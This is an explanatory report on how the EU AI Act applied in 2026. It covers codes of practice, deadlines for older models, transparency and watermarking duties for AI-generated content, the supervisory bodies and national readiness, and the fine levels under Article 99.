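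The AI Office also promised that during the first year, up to 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with them. Since then, the Commission has expected full compliance from everyone. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which coordinates how they apply the Code and first met at the end of January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*).

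A company that has not signed the Code of Practice must explain to the AI Office how it complies. The European Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with those in the Code, and warns that companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. This is reasonable, because the AI Office knows less about what they do. But it puts some pressure on companies to sign the Code, which is officially voluntary, and makes the Code the standard of comparison even for Meta, which has not signed.

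#### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus replaced Article 56(6), which covers how codes of practice are assessed. Previously, the AI Office and the Board jointly assessed whether a code was adequate. Under the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2026), the Commission makes the assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The member states, which make up the Board, therefore now advise on the assessment instead of sharing in it. The Commission must still publish its conclusion.

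The old paragraph also let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure, and so give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The new paragraph omits this power. The Act never explained what general validity would have meant for a company that had refused to sign, such as Meta. The Commission can still adopt common rules if it finds a code inadequate, under Article 56(9), which the Omnibus left unchanged.

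None of this changes what signatories of the 2025 Code must do, and the Commission and the Board had already approved it under the old procedure.

### Models from before August 2025

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. A provider may well have to comply already for one model while it has another year for an older one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to work out which of their models have this extra time and to record their reasons.

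The date also matters for later versions of a model, because the European Commission counts everything a provider develops from the same main training run as one model, including versions improved through further training. The extra time covers the model's entire lifecycle. So if a company released a model in May 2025 and gave it extra training and a new name in 2026, the new version also seems to have until August 2027. A model from a new main training run does not get the extra time, and neither did models that were still in training on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected providers to notify it of any models in that last group with systemic risk within two weeks of that date.

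Some old models can never comply fully. A developer may no longer know exactly what was in a 2022 web crawl, and it cannot easily remove a book from a model trained on it. The Commission does not require providers to retrain these models, or make them unlearn particular works, where that is impossible. It also makes allowances where information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover. Providers must disclose and justify these gaps in their copyright policy and training summary. By the 2027 deadline, an author whose book is in the model may therefore see an explanation but no change to the model.

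### Evidence on compliance

Outsiders can read providers' training summaries but not their technical documentation, which goes to the AI Office. The Office has been receiving information from providers since August 2025 and has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them about how they handle systemic risks. It says that most of the relevant providers are implementing the Code, which is encouraging, but it gives no figures or names.

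The best public evidence concerns safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will test and control their most capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least twelve companies had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year. The report also notes that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's capabilities to the real-world harm they could cause. For instance, a company might promise to act when a model reaches a certain score on a biology test without explaining what someone could do with such a model.

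In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. The scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide, judge whether its planned response was adequate or check whether it had kept its word.

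Low scores do not show that these companies were breaking the AI Act. The researchers adapted practices from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades, such as aviation and nuclear power, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company may also do more or less than it promises in its public framework. The study appeared in December 2025, eight months before the AI Office gained enforcement powers, and companies may have improved their frameworks since.

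The vagueness is still a problem for enforcement because the AI Office intends to supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they keep their commitments, and a commitment to take "appropriate" measures at an "appropriate" time is hard to break. The Office can ask for more detail in its dialogues, but the public may not see the answers.

A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that, of their earlier voluntary promises, companies had best kept those on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst kept those on protecting their models' weights from theft. Article 55 now makes that protection compulsory for models with systemic risk. This duty is among the hardest for outsiders to check, because publishing a company's full security arrangements would help attackers.

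## Telling people about AI and marking its output

Article 50 of the AI Act is meant to let people know when AI has talked to them, analysed them or made what they are looking at. It binds companies that make or use AI systems such as chatbots and image generators, but not laboratories that only supply the underlying model. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus delayed only one of its duties, and only for older generative systems.

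| Duty | Binds | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, Article 50(1) | Providers | Cases where this is obvious. Systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, unless the public uses them to report crime. |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and make them detectable, 50(2) | Providers | Standard editing, and changes that do not substantially alter the input. Systems authorised for fighting crime. |
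| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, 50(3) | Deployers | Systems that the law permits for fighting crime |
| Disclose deep fakes, 50(4) | Deployers | Uses authorised for fighting crime. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a lighter disclosure. |
| Disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, 50(4) | Deployers | Text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. Uses authorised for fighting crime. |

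The main guide to these duties is the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which appeared thirteen days before the duties began. Under the guidelines, people must be informed clearly, and no later than their first contact with the system or the content. Free and open-source systems must also comply. Disclosure doesn't make content legal, so a nude deep fake that Article 5 prohibits remains prohibited even if it is labelled.

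### The four extra months

Providers of generative systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. Providers of newer systems had to mark it from launch, and deployers got no extra time. The delay applied only to marking. For example, a chatbot from 2025 that could generate images had to identify itself as AI from August, but its images could stay unmarked until December.

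Nobody has to mark output or label deep fakes from before 2 August. For text on matters of public interest, the publication date counts, so an article a company generated in July and published in September needed a label unless it qualified for the editorial exemption. The Commission encourages companies to label old deep fakes they still distribute, but it doesn't expect them to search their archives or change printed packaging.

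The guidelines contain no explicit rule on older systems that a provider updated after August. This mattered because chatbot makers often put a new model into an existing product. One could argue that the product was still the old system and had until December, or that the new model made it a new system that had to mark its output at once. The AI company Anthropic went by the model's launch date. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched since 2 August support marking from their first day, and the company has been adding marks to earlier ones. The question has mattered much less since 2 December, when the duty began to cover old systems too.

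The European Commission makes clear that Article 50 still applies to older high-risk systems despite their exemption in Article 111(2). Since August, an old recruitment chatbot has therefore had to tell applicants that it is a machine.

### Talking to a machine

Article 50(1) covers systems that exchange information or actions directly with people, such as chatbots, voice assistants and robotic pets. It does not cover spam filters, translation tools or AI that makes suggestions to a customer adviser who writes her own replies. A chatbot is still covered even if an employee could in theory step in and check what it writes.

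Providers do not have to tell people they are interacting with AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, a standard from consumer law. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a public helpdesk chatbot does not, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one.

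#### A voice agent for billing complaints

If an electricity company buys a voice agent to handle billing complaints, the agent's provider must design it to tell callers at the start that it is AI. "I'm Emma, your assistant" is not enough, because an assistant may be human. A beep or a sentence in the terms and conditions is also not enough on its own. One clear statement is usually sufficient, but the European Commission lists complaints among the riskier contexts where reminders are likely to be necessary. The agent must also say that it is AI whenever a caller asks.

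The agent's voice is synthetic audio, so the marking duty applies too. The Commission allows an exception for content that people consume live and nobody records, if marking is not technically feasible and they know AI generated it. An electricity company that records its calls can't rely on that exception.

If the software also infers callers' anger from their voices, the electricity company itself has to tell them that such a system is operating, because Article 50(3) binds the deployer. The article doesn't require the company to explain why it uses the system, although the GDPR may. The same duty applies to biometric categorisation, even where the system is not high-risk. For example, a museum that sorts visitors into age groups by their faces could put a notice at each entrance to the room where it does this.

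#### Agents that contact other people

AI agents can also book tables, negotiate and send emails to people who never chose to use AI. The Commission wants an agent to disclose both that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50(1) mentions only the first, so a provider could reasonably contest the second.

A provider often cannot predict whom its agent will contact. When it cannot, it must instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

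### Deep fakes, satire and edited news

Under the Act, a *deep fake* is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles existing people, things, places or events, and that someone could wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic picture of an invented family might be a deep fake. This reading stretches the word considerably, and a court might not accept it, though the Commission is right that an invented scene can deceive people just as a doctored one can.

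To count as a deep fake, content must still be capable of misleading someone. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deep fake, and neither is an advertisement showing a real car in front of an artificial landscape, if it represents the car accurately. A picture that makes a product look better than it does in real life can be a deep fake.

Deployers have to give deep fakes a label that people can notice without a tool, so an invisible mark is not enough. But someone who makes a deep fake for purely personal, non-professional reasons has no duty to label it, even if they post it on social media. A platform that only hosts the deep fake has no such duty under the AI Act either, although the Digital Services Act may require the largest platforms to act. A deep fake made for personal reasons can therefore reach millions of people without a label, and the provider's machine-readable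 mark may be the only sign in the file that AI was used.

#### A satirical video

If a comedy programme generates a realistic, satirical video of the finance minister, the video is a deep fake and the programme must disclose that it is AI-generated. The programme may do this in a way that does not spoil the humour. A small caption at the beginning would probably be enough, if viewers are likely to see it.

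The lighter rule applies only if the satire is evident to viewers from, for example, the style and context. If the programme posts the same clip on its own under a headline about budget cuts, people may take it for news, so the ordinary labelling rule applies. The Commission also holds that a deep fake that both informs and entertains should be treated as informative. That could be difficult for satirical news programmes, which try to do both.

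#### A news article with a responsible editor

Suppose a local newspaper uses AI to summarise a decision by the town council. It can publish the summary without a label if two conditions are met:

- Someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance, including at least a fact-check, or an editor has exercised real control over it.
- A person or company holds editorial responsibility, and readers can easily find out who that is and how to contact them.

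A spellcheck or a quick approval doesn't satisfy the first condition, and another AI system cannot do the review. The newspaper also loses the exemption if it lets AI make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. An automatic tool that rewrites opening paragraphs to attract more readers could make such changes without the editor noticing.

The exemption covers only text, so the newspaper still has to label a realistic AI picture of the council meeting, even if the editor approves it. The maker of the writing tool must also still mark the text. Because the newspaper can use AI heavily without labeling the article, a missing label does not mean that a human wrote it.

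### What must carry a machine-readable mark

Providers must mark synthetic content and make sure people can detect it. The Commission considers a mark insufficient without a means of detection.

Correcting grammar is the clearest exemption. A provider does not have to mark an employee's report if its chatbot only fixes the commas, but it does have to mark a summary written by the same chatbot, because the duty depends on the content, not the product. A request to make the report "sound more professional" could fall on either side, because the European Commission exempts minor stylistic polishing but not changes that affect meaning, style or intent. A provider can hardly assess every request this way, so it may find it easier to mark everything.

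Anthropic seems to have done roughly that. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that translations carry the company's mark because Claude chooses every word. Yet the Commission lists AI translation among its examples of exempt editing. The Porto furniture maker's translated assembly manuals could therefore carry a mark that the law does not require.

The marking duty also does not cover source code, single words, image captions or messages that only machines read. Providers of some business tools may leave technical output unmarked if it stays within a small professional group and they take precautions to prevent it from being shared outside the company.

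### How marking works

Providers mainly use three kinds of technique:

| Technique | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The provider attaches a note to the file that records its origin, and signs the note cryptographically. | Screenshots, re-saving and format conversion can remove it. Copied text leaves it behind. |
| Watermark | The system hides a pattern in the pixels, sound or words themselves. | Heavy editing can destroy it, and short text may hold too little of it. |
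| Fingerprint or log | The provider stores a compact description or a copy of each output, and compares suspicious content with its records. | Altered content may not match. Checking depends on the provider's records, which may hold personal data. |

The signature in metadata lets anyone check who issued the note and whether the file has changed since. The most common standard, which camera makers also use, is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to OpenAI, such metadata can show how a file was made, while a watermark generally gives less context but may survive more changes. A screenshot of an image that carries both still has the watermark.

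The Act requires marking and detection to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as this is technically feasible. A provider may use a single technique if that technique meets these requirements. But the Commission accepts metadata alone, which is less robust, only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the car. A public image generator that uses only metadata would have trouble meeting the standard, because a screenshot of an image does not keep the image's metadata.

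#### A watermark made of word choices

Text is harder to mark than images because it contains far less data to hide a pattern in. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, proposed the general approach in 2022.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well, such as "big" and "large". A random number normally settles the choice. With this kind of watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words settle it instead. A simplified version works like this:

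1. The model draws two candidate words at random, using its normal probabilities.
2. The key and the preceding words give each possible word a value of 0 or 1, which are equally likely.
3. The candidate with the higher value wins, and a coin toss decides a tie.
4. Later, someone with the key recalculates the values and counts the words with a 1.

If "big" and "large" are equally likely, the two draws differ half the time. When they differ, the winner has a 1 unless both words have a 0, so its chance of having a 1 is 75%. When both draws are the same word, the chance is 50%. The average is 62.5%, compared with 50% for text that a human wrote without the key. Averaged over all possible keys, the model still picks each word as often as before.

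A watermarked text with 200 such choices would have about 125 ones, while a human text would have about 100. About one human text in 4,000 would reach 125 by chance. With 20 choices, a watermarked text would have 12 or 13 ones, but about one human text in eight would reach 13, so a school could not fairly accuse a student on that evidence.

The signal also disappears when the model has little choice. If one word has a 99% probability each time, 200 words would contain about 101 ones instead of 100. Watermarks are therefore weak in factual passages, exact code, and proofread text where the model changed only a few words. SynthID-Text runs more rounds of this contest for each word, which strengthens the signal, but it has the same limits.

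#### How well the marks hold up

Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI's tests showed editing can weaken its text watermark. Jonas Geiping, who studies watermarks at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, told Search Engine Journal that paraphrasing can remove a watermark but does not always do so, and that light paraphrasing is not enough to remove one from a long document.

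In a 2023 experiment by Geiping and colleagues, people strongly paraphrased watermarked text, and the researchers could still detect the watermark after seeing 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Detection would therefore often work for a long essay but not for a product review. The experiment used an older method, so its figures don't carry over directly to Claude or ChatGPT. Independent figures for those services' watermarks do not seem to exist yet.

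Soon after Anthropic's announcement, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says can remove Claude's watermark, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow. The Commission's definition of robustness covers deliberate attacks like this as well as common alterations, but it does not require providers to use technology that does not exist yet.

A detected watermark shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not who had the ideas or wrote the first draft. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that text can trigger detection even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Anthropic added two days later that a few corrections might not be enough to register.

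### The code of practice on marking and labelling

Providers and deployers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Section 1 covers marking and detection for providers, and Section 2 covers labels on deep fakes and text for deployers. A company can sign either section, but it cannot choose individual commitments within one.

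The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board have found the code adequate, as Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports. Signing it has much the same effect as signing the code for general-purpose models, and companies that don't sign can again expect more questions.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed section 1 and 219 section 2, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers are more varied and include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian news sites.

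The November list of signatories does not include xAI, whose Grok produced the images that led to the new prohibitions in Article 5. Amazon, Apple, the image generator Midjourney and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, are also missing. A company can still mark its output without signing. Adobe is not on the list either, but it was a founding member of the C2PA coalition.

### Objections to marking and labelling

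#### That text cannot be marked well enough

The Act requires marking only as far as is technically feasible. Watermarks fail on short or factual text, and determined users can remove them. The people with the most reason to hide their use of AI are also the most likely to try. A watermark can still identify much of the text that people copy without trying to hide anything, so it is useful for estimating, say, how many articles on a website came from Claude, but much less useful for catching a careful fraudster.

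Some critics also argue that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences which words the model chooses. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), citing Euractiv, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the threshold agreed after discussions with major providers is 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Anthropic cites a test in which Google DeepMind used the watermark on some of its Gemini chatbot's answers and found no statistically significant difference in how users rated them. This is good evidence that the watermark does not harm ordinary chatbot answers, though average ratings might not reveal a small loss of quality in, for example, poetry.

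Marking also doesn't help when a tool's maker ignores the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* raised this problem in May, when OpenAI's commitments were still voluntary. Since August the law has also covered those tools if they are offered in the EU, wherever their makers are based. But an anonymous developer who releases an image generator that doesn't mark its output may be hard to find. People who come to rely on marks may also trust unmarked fakes more.

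#### That there will be too many labels

Too many labels could make people stop noticing them, as many already do with cookie banners. The Commission's broad reading of "existing" adds to this risk because it could require labels on realistic stock pictures that would mislead nobody about anything important. Companies also have a commercial reason to worry about labels, since engagement with media may drop significantly once people know AI generated it. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge pointed to evidence of this in a Politico article that Uuk summarises.

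The European Commission has partly answered this objection. It considers one prominent notice enough for most chatbots, exempts routine editing, and warns companies about "banner blindness". Machine-readable marks add no clutter, since people see the result only when they check. The drop in engagement is a weak argument against labels, because if readers lose interest when they learn how a company made an article, the information evidently matters to them.

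A teacher or employer may treat a detected mark as proof that someone did not do their own work, even if that person only asked Claude for a translation. Anthropic warns against this conclusion, but the Act gives the accused person no specific way to contest it.

### What services had done by December 2026

OpenAI was already marking images when it added watermarks to supported audio on 31 July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*. On 5 October it announced that it would extend watermarking to text in the EU, covering ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Bonk's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026) reports that the watermark will also apply to code, which goes beyond what the Commission's guidelines require.

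Southern reports that companies that build products through OpenAI's programming interface can opt in to the text watermark. A start-up that sells a writing app under its own name is the provider of that app, so it probably breaches Article 50 if it leaves the watermark off and has no other way to mark the text.

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because, it said in August, it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. In early December it listed 19 Claude models, all with text watermarks. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. Whether those six fully comply depends on whether Anthropic could feasibly have done better. United Nations University notes that Claude's marks cover only text and files, but Article 50 does not require more of a system that cannot generate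 audio or video.

Detection has made less progress than marking. Anyone can check images and supported audio with OpenAI's public tool, and files from Claude with a free checker. But Anthropic's detector for text written by Claude is still in private preview, open only to certain groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations.

Anthropic describes this restricted access as consistent with the code, which the Commission has approved. But in its guidelines the Commission also expects providers to make detection available to people who may see the content, so a signatory may follow the code and still fall short of the guidelines. There is a reasonable argument for restricting access, since anyone with an unlimited public detector could keep rewording a text until the mark disappeared. A daily limit on checks would reduce that risk and still let the reader test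 her letter.

The extra time ended on 2 December. That day, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Aaronson told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

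## Who supervises AI systems

National authorities supervise most companies that make or use AI systems. The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, and since 2 August 2026 it has also been the only supervisor of certain AI systems, including chatbots that laboratories build on their own models. When the Omnibus divided supervision this way, several member states had not yet appointed any national supervisors.

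### The bodies and their tasks

| Body | Task | Can it give orders or impose fines? |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities | Check AI systems on the market and receive complaints | Yes, under national penalty rules |
| Single point of contact | One of those authorities, which represents its country towards the public, the Commission and other member states | Yes, in its role as a market surveillance authority |
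| AI Office | Supervises general-purpose AI models and the AI systems listed in Article 75 | Yes |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Supervises AI that the EU's own institutions and agencies use | Yes |
| European Artificial Intelligence Board | Coordinates the member states and advises them and the Commission | No |
| Scientific panel | Gives independent technical advice and can alert the AI Office to risky models | No |
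| Advisory forum | Gives the views of companies, civil society and academia | No |

Market surveillance authorities already check goods such as toys and electrical equipment under EU product law. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists their powers over AI companies: they can monitor systems remotely, request corrections, impose penalties, and see documentation, data sets and source code.

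Authorities cannot yet use their most intrusive powers. Article 74 gives them full access to training data and source code only for high-risk systems, and in the Commission's interpretation no system is high-risk before December 2027. An authority that suspects a breach of the transparency rules has to rely on its general powers under product law, which still let it demand documents and technical information.

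A country with several authorities must choose one as its single point of contact. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* explains that this body deals with the AI Office and with authorities in other countries. Each country also needs a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems before launch.

The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine an EU institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and €750,000 for other breaches, far less than the maximum for a large company. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the Supervisor also oversees any AI that the Office uses.

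The other three bodies only advise. The Board has one representative from each member state, and its purpose, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, is to make the application of the Act consistent. National authorities can consult the scientific panel's experts too, though they may have to pay. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the advisory forum did not elect its two co-chairs or adopt its rules of procedure until its second meeting, on 16 November. One co-chair is from a digital rights group and the other is from a Portuguese AI company.

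### What the Omnibus moved to Brussels

The original Article 75 let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was based on. It did not expressly exclude national authorities from supervising these systems. It was also unclear whether the rule covered a corporate group that developed the model in one subsidiary and the system in another.

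In the Omnibus, the European Union made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems:

- AI systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both
- AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine

The Commission designates platforms and search engines as very large under the Digital Services Act, generally when at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month.

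In both groups, the AI Office supervises the system's provider. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. National authorities continue to supervise all other deployers.

Some systems stay with national authorities even if one company made both the system and the model:

- systems related to products under Annex I, such as medical devices
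- systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice, such as a tool that helps judges research the law

The exception for police and banks contains an unclear cross-reference. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but that paragraph covers only financial institutions. That condition probably applies only to the banks, since otherwise the words about police and border authorities would have no effect.

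These exceptions do not apply to systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor still supervises the EU institutions' own systems, over which the AI Office has no power.

#### Four cases

| System | Who supervises its provider? | Who supervises a separate company that uses it? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office | National authority |
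| A start-up's writing app, built on that laboratory's model | National authority | National authority |
| An assistant inside a very large platform | AI Office | National authority |
| A bank's own credit-scoring tool | National authority, normally the financial supervisor | National authority |

Two authorities can supervise the laboratory's chatbot at the same time. If an advertising agency in Milan uses the chatbot to make a deep fake video, the AI Office checks whether the laboratory's system marked the video, and an Italian authority checks whether the agency labelled it. Each authority can fine only the company it checks.

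National authorities continue to supervise the start-up's app because the start-up is not part of the laboratory's group. The AI Office supervises the laboratory only as the provider of the underlying model. If the laboratory buys the start-up, the AI Office takes over supervision of the app, even if the app does not change.

The start-up may also have to deal with several national authorities, because the AI Act does not give it a single lead authority. The Act does have procedures for sharing findings and settling disagreements between countries. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, contrasts the Act with the GDPR, whose "one-stop shop" makes data protection authorities cooperate on cross-border cases.

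If a social network adds an assistant under its own name, the AI Office supervises that assistant because the network is its provider, even if the network licenses the model from a laboratory. It is less clear how closely a system must be connected to a platform to be "integrated" into it. A retailer's own chatbot on its page in a very large online marketplace would be a borderline case.

Platforms also have to assess the risks of their services under the Digital Services Act. Recital 32 describes those assessments as the "first point of entry" for examining an AI system inside a platform. The AI Office can still investigate and fine the provider under the AI Act afterwards.

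The national body that supervises the bank usually supervises its AI tool too, because Article 74(6) makes financial supervisors responsible for high-risk systems connected with financial services, including credit scoring. But if no system counts as high-risk before December 2027, the general market surveillance authority may be responsible until then. That authority would have little to check beyond the prohibitions, AI literacy and any chatbot attached to the tool.

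If the bank instead bought a finished scoring tool that a laboratory had built on the laboratory's own model, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory, because the exception covers systems that financial institutions provide, not those they buy.

### The AI Office's powers over systems

Articles 75a to 75d of the Act, all added by the Omnibus, set out how the AI Office enforces the rules on these systems. It has separate powers over models. A case about a chatbot that leaves its text unmarked could go like this:

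1. **Questions.** The AI Office asks the company for information. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer must be correct. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company has to answer.
2. **Investigation.** If the Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open an investigation and must notify the company. It can order the company to give access to the system, explain it and keep relevant data.
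3. **Inspection.** Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.
4. **Preliminary findings.** The Office tells the company what it believes is wrong and which measures it is considering.
5. **Commitments or a decision.** The company can offer to fix the problem, and the Office can make that promise binding and close the case. Otherwise it can find a breach, order the company to comply within a reasonable period and impose a fine.

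The Office can use many of its powers before it formally opens an investigation. It can also reopen a case that ended with commitments from a company if the company breaks them, the facts change materially, or the company supplied incorrect information.

Inspections will probably matter less than in a cartel case, because the Office cannot enter a building in California, where much of a laboratory's evidence may be. It will likely be more useful to order the laboratory to give the Office's experts access to the system and explain how it works.

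#### Limits and safeguards

Some countries require a judge's permission for an inspection. The judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not demand the Office's case file or review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision is legal. It can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Companies have a right to see the case against them, except for confidential information and the authorities' internal documents. The Office has five years from the end of a continuing breach to act. It must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, with the names of the companies involved.

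The Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, but under recital 32, officials working under one law can use information collected under the other only if the company agrees.

#### What national authorities can still do

A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies cannot investigate it independently, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request that describes the facts and the provisions at issue. The Office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. If it acts, it must keep the authority's country informed of major developments.

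The Office must also notify the national authority before it restricts or withdraws a system from that country's market. If the Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national authority must assist it.

### How ready the member states were

Kroet reported that Ireland had named about 15 authorities by September 2025, a month after the deadline for naming them, and was among the few member states that were ready. That month, 31 civil society organisations complained in EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025) that governments were missing their deadlines "as the Commission cheers them on". A Commission survey soon supported their complaint, finding that only two of the 17 countries that replied had passed a national law, according to Bertuzzi's *Most EU countries won't have national AI laws ready before 2026* (2025).

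Marcelin notes that by March 2026 the European Commission's list contained single points of contact for eight of the 27 member states. In an April version of the list, the Commission marked three of the eight, those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision.

The closest detailed count to 2 August comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act country by country. On 17 June 2026 it listed:

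- nine countries with both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia
- twelve that had appointed one authority, published a bill or announced a plan
- six with no authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece

The Institute's count and the Commission's measure different things. According to the Institute, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta had designated authorities, but the Commission's April list had no contact point for them. Latvia had a contact point on that list, while the Institute knew only of a recommendation in a ministry's report. A company looking for whom to contact in these countries might have had to read national legislation.

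#### Germany and Denmark

Germany's law took effect on 29 July 2026, four days before the general application date, and made the Bundesnetzagentur the main supervisor and central complaints office, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*.

Denmark is harder to classify because the sources appear to conflict. The Future of Life Institute counts it as ready because a law in force since August 2025 designates three authorities. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that Denmark's digital ministry said in August 2026 it was still working on naming supervisors. A bill on supervision had lapsed because of the March election, and the ministry hoped to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Both accounts could be true if the 2025 law covers only the rules that applied at the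 time, such as the prohibitions, and not the transparency rules.

Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told the Danish news agency that people who found an unlabelled deep fake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the business group Dansk Industri objected that companies cannot put off complying until the next parliamentary year, so they should be able to expect an authority that can advise them.

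#### After August

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) includes a map, published on 1 September, of 72 authorities in the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. About two thirds of these countries divide supervision among existing regulators, such as those for finance and data protection, and about a quarter concentrate it in one main body. The map is better evidence of how countries want to organise supervision than of whether it works yet. For example, it places Belgium among the countries with one main body, although the Belgian parliament still had not passed the necessary law in December.

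The Greens' November list of countries without an authority contained only Austria, Belgium and Croatia. If that list is complete, Bulgaria, Estonia and Greece each named an authority between June and November. Once named, an authority still needs staff, money and a procedure for complaints.

If a country misses the deadline for naming its AI authorities, the Commission can take it to court through an infringement procedure. The Commission had apparently not started one by late November, when members of Parliament were still calling for it to do so. It may have been reluctant to sue over a timetable it was proposing to change. That explanation has become weaker since July, because the Omnibus did not extend the deadline.

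### Fines under Article 99

Article 99 sets three maximum fines, each with a fixed amount and a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year:

- €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of other listed duties, including the transparency rules
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which are broadly companies with fewer than 250 employees and a turnover of up to €50 million.

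The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, which are companies too large to count as SMEs but with fewer than 750 employees and, broadly, a turnover of up to €150 million. But the new Article 99(6a) covers only the second and third kinds of fine, so a small mid-cap that uses a prohibited practice still risks the higher maximum.

| Company | Prohibited practice | Transparency breach | Misleading information |
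|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, turnover €20 billion | €1.4 billion | €600 million | €200 million |
| Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million | €35 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Small firm, turnover €4 million | €280,000 | €120,000 | €40,000 |

For example, 7% of the small mid-cap's turnover is €7 million, so the higher figure, €35 million, is its maximum. That is 35% of its turnover, five times the large firm's maximum as a share of turnover.

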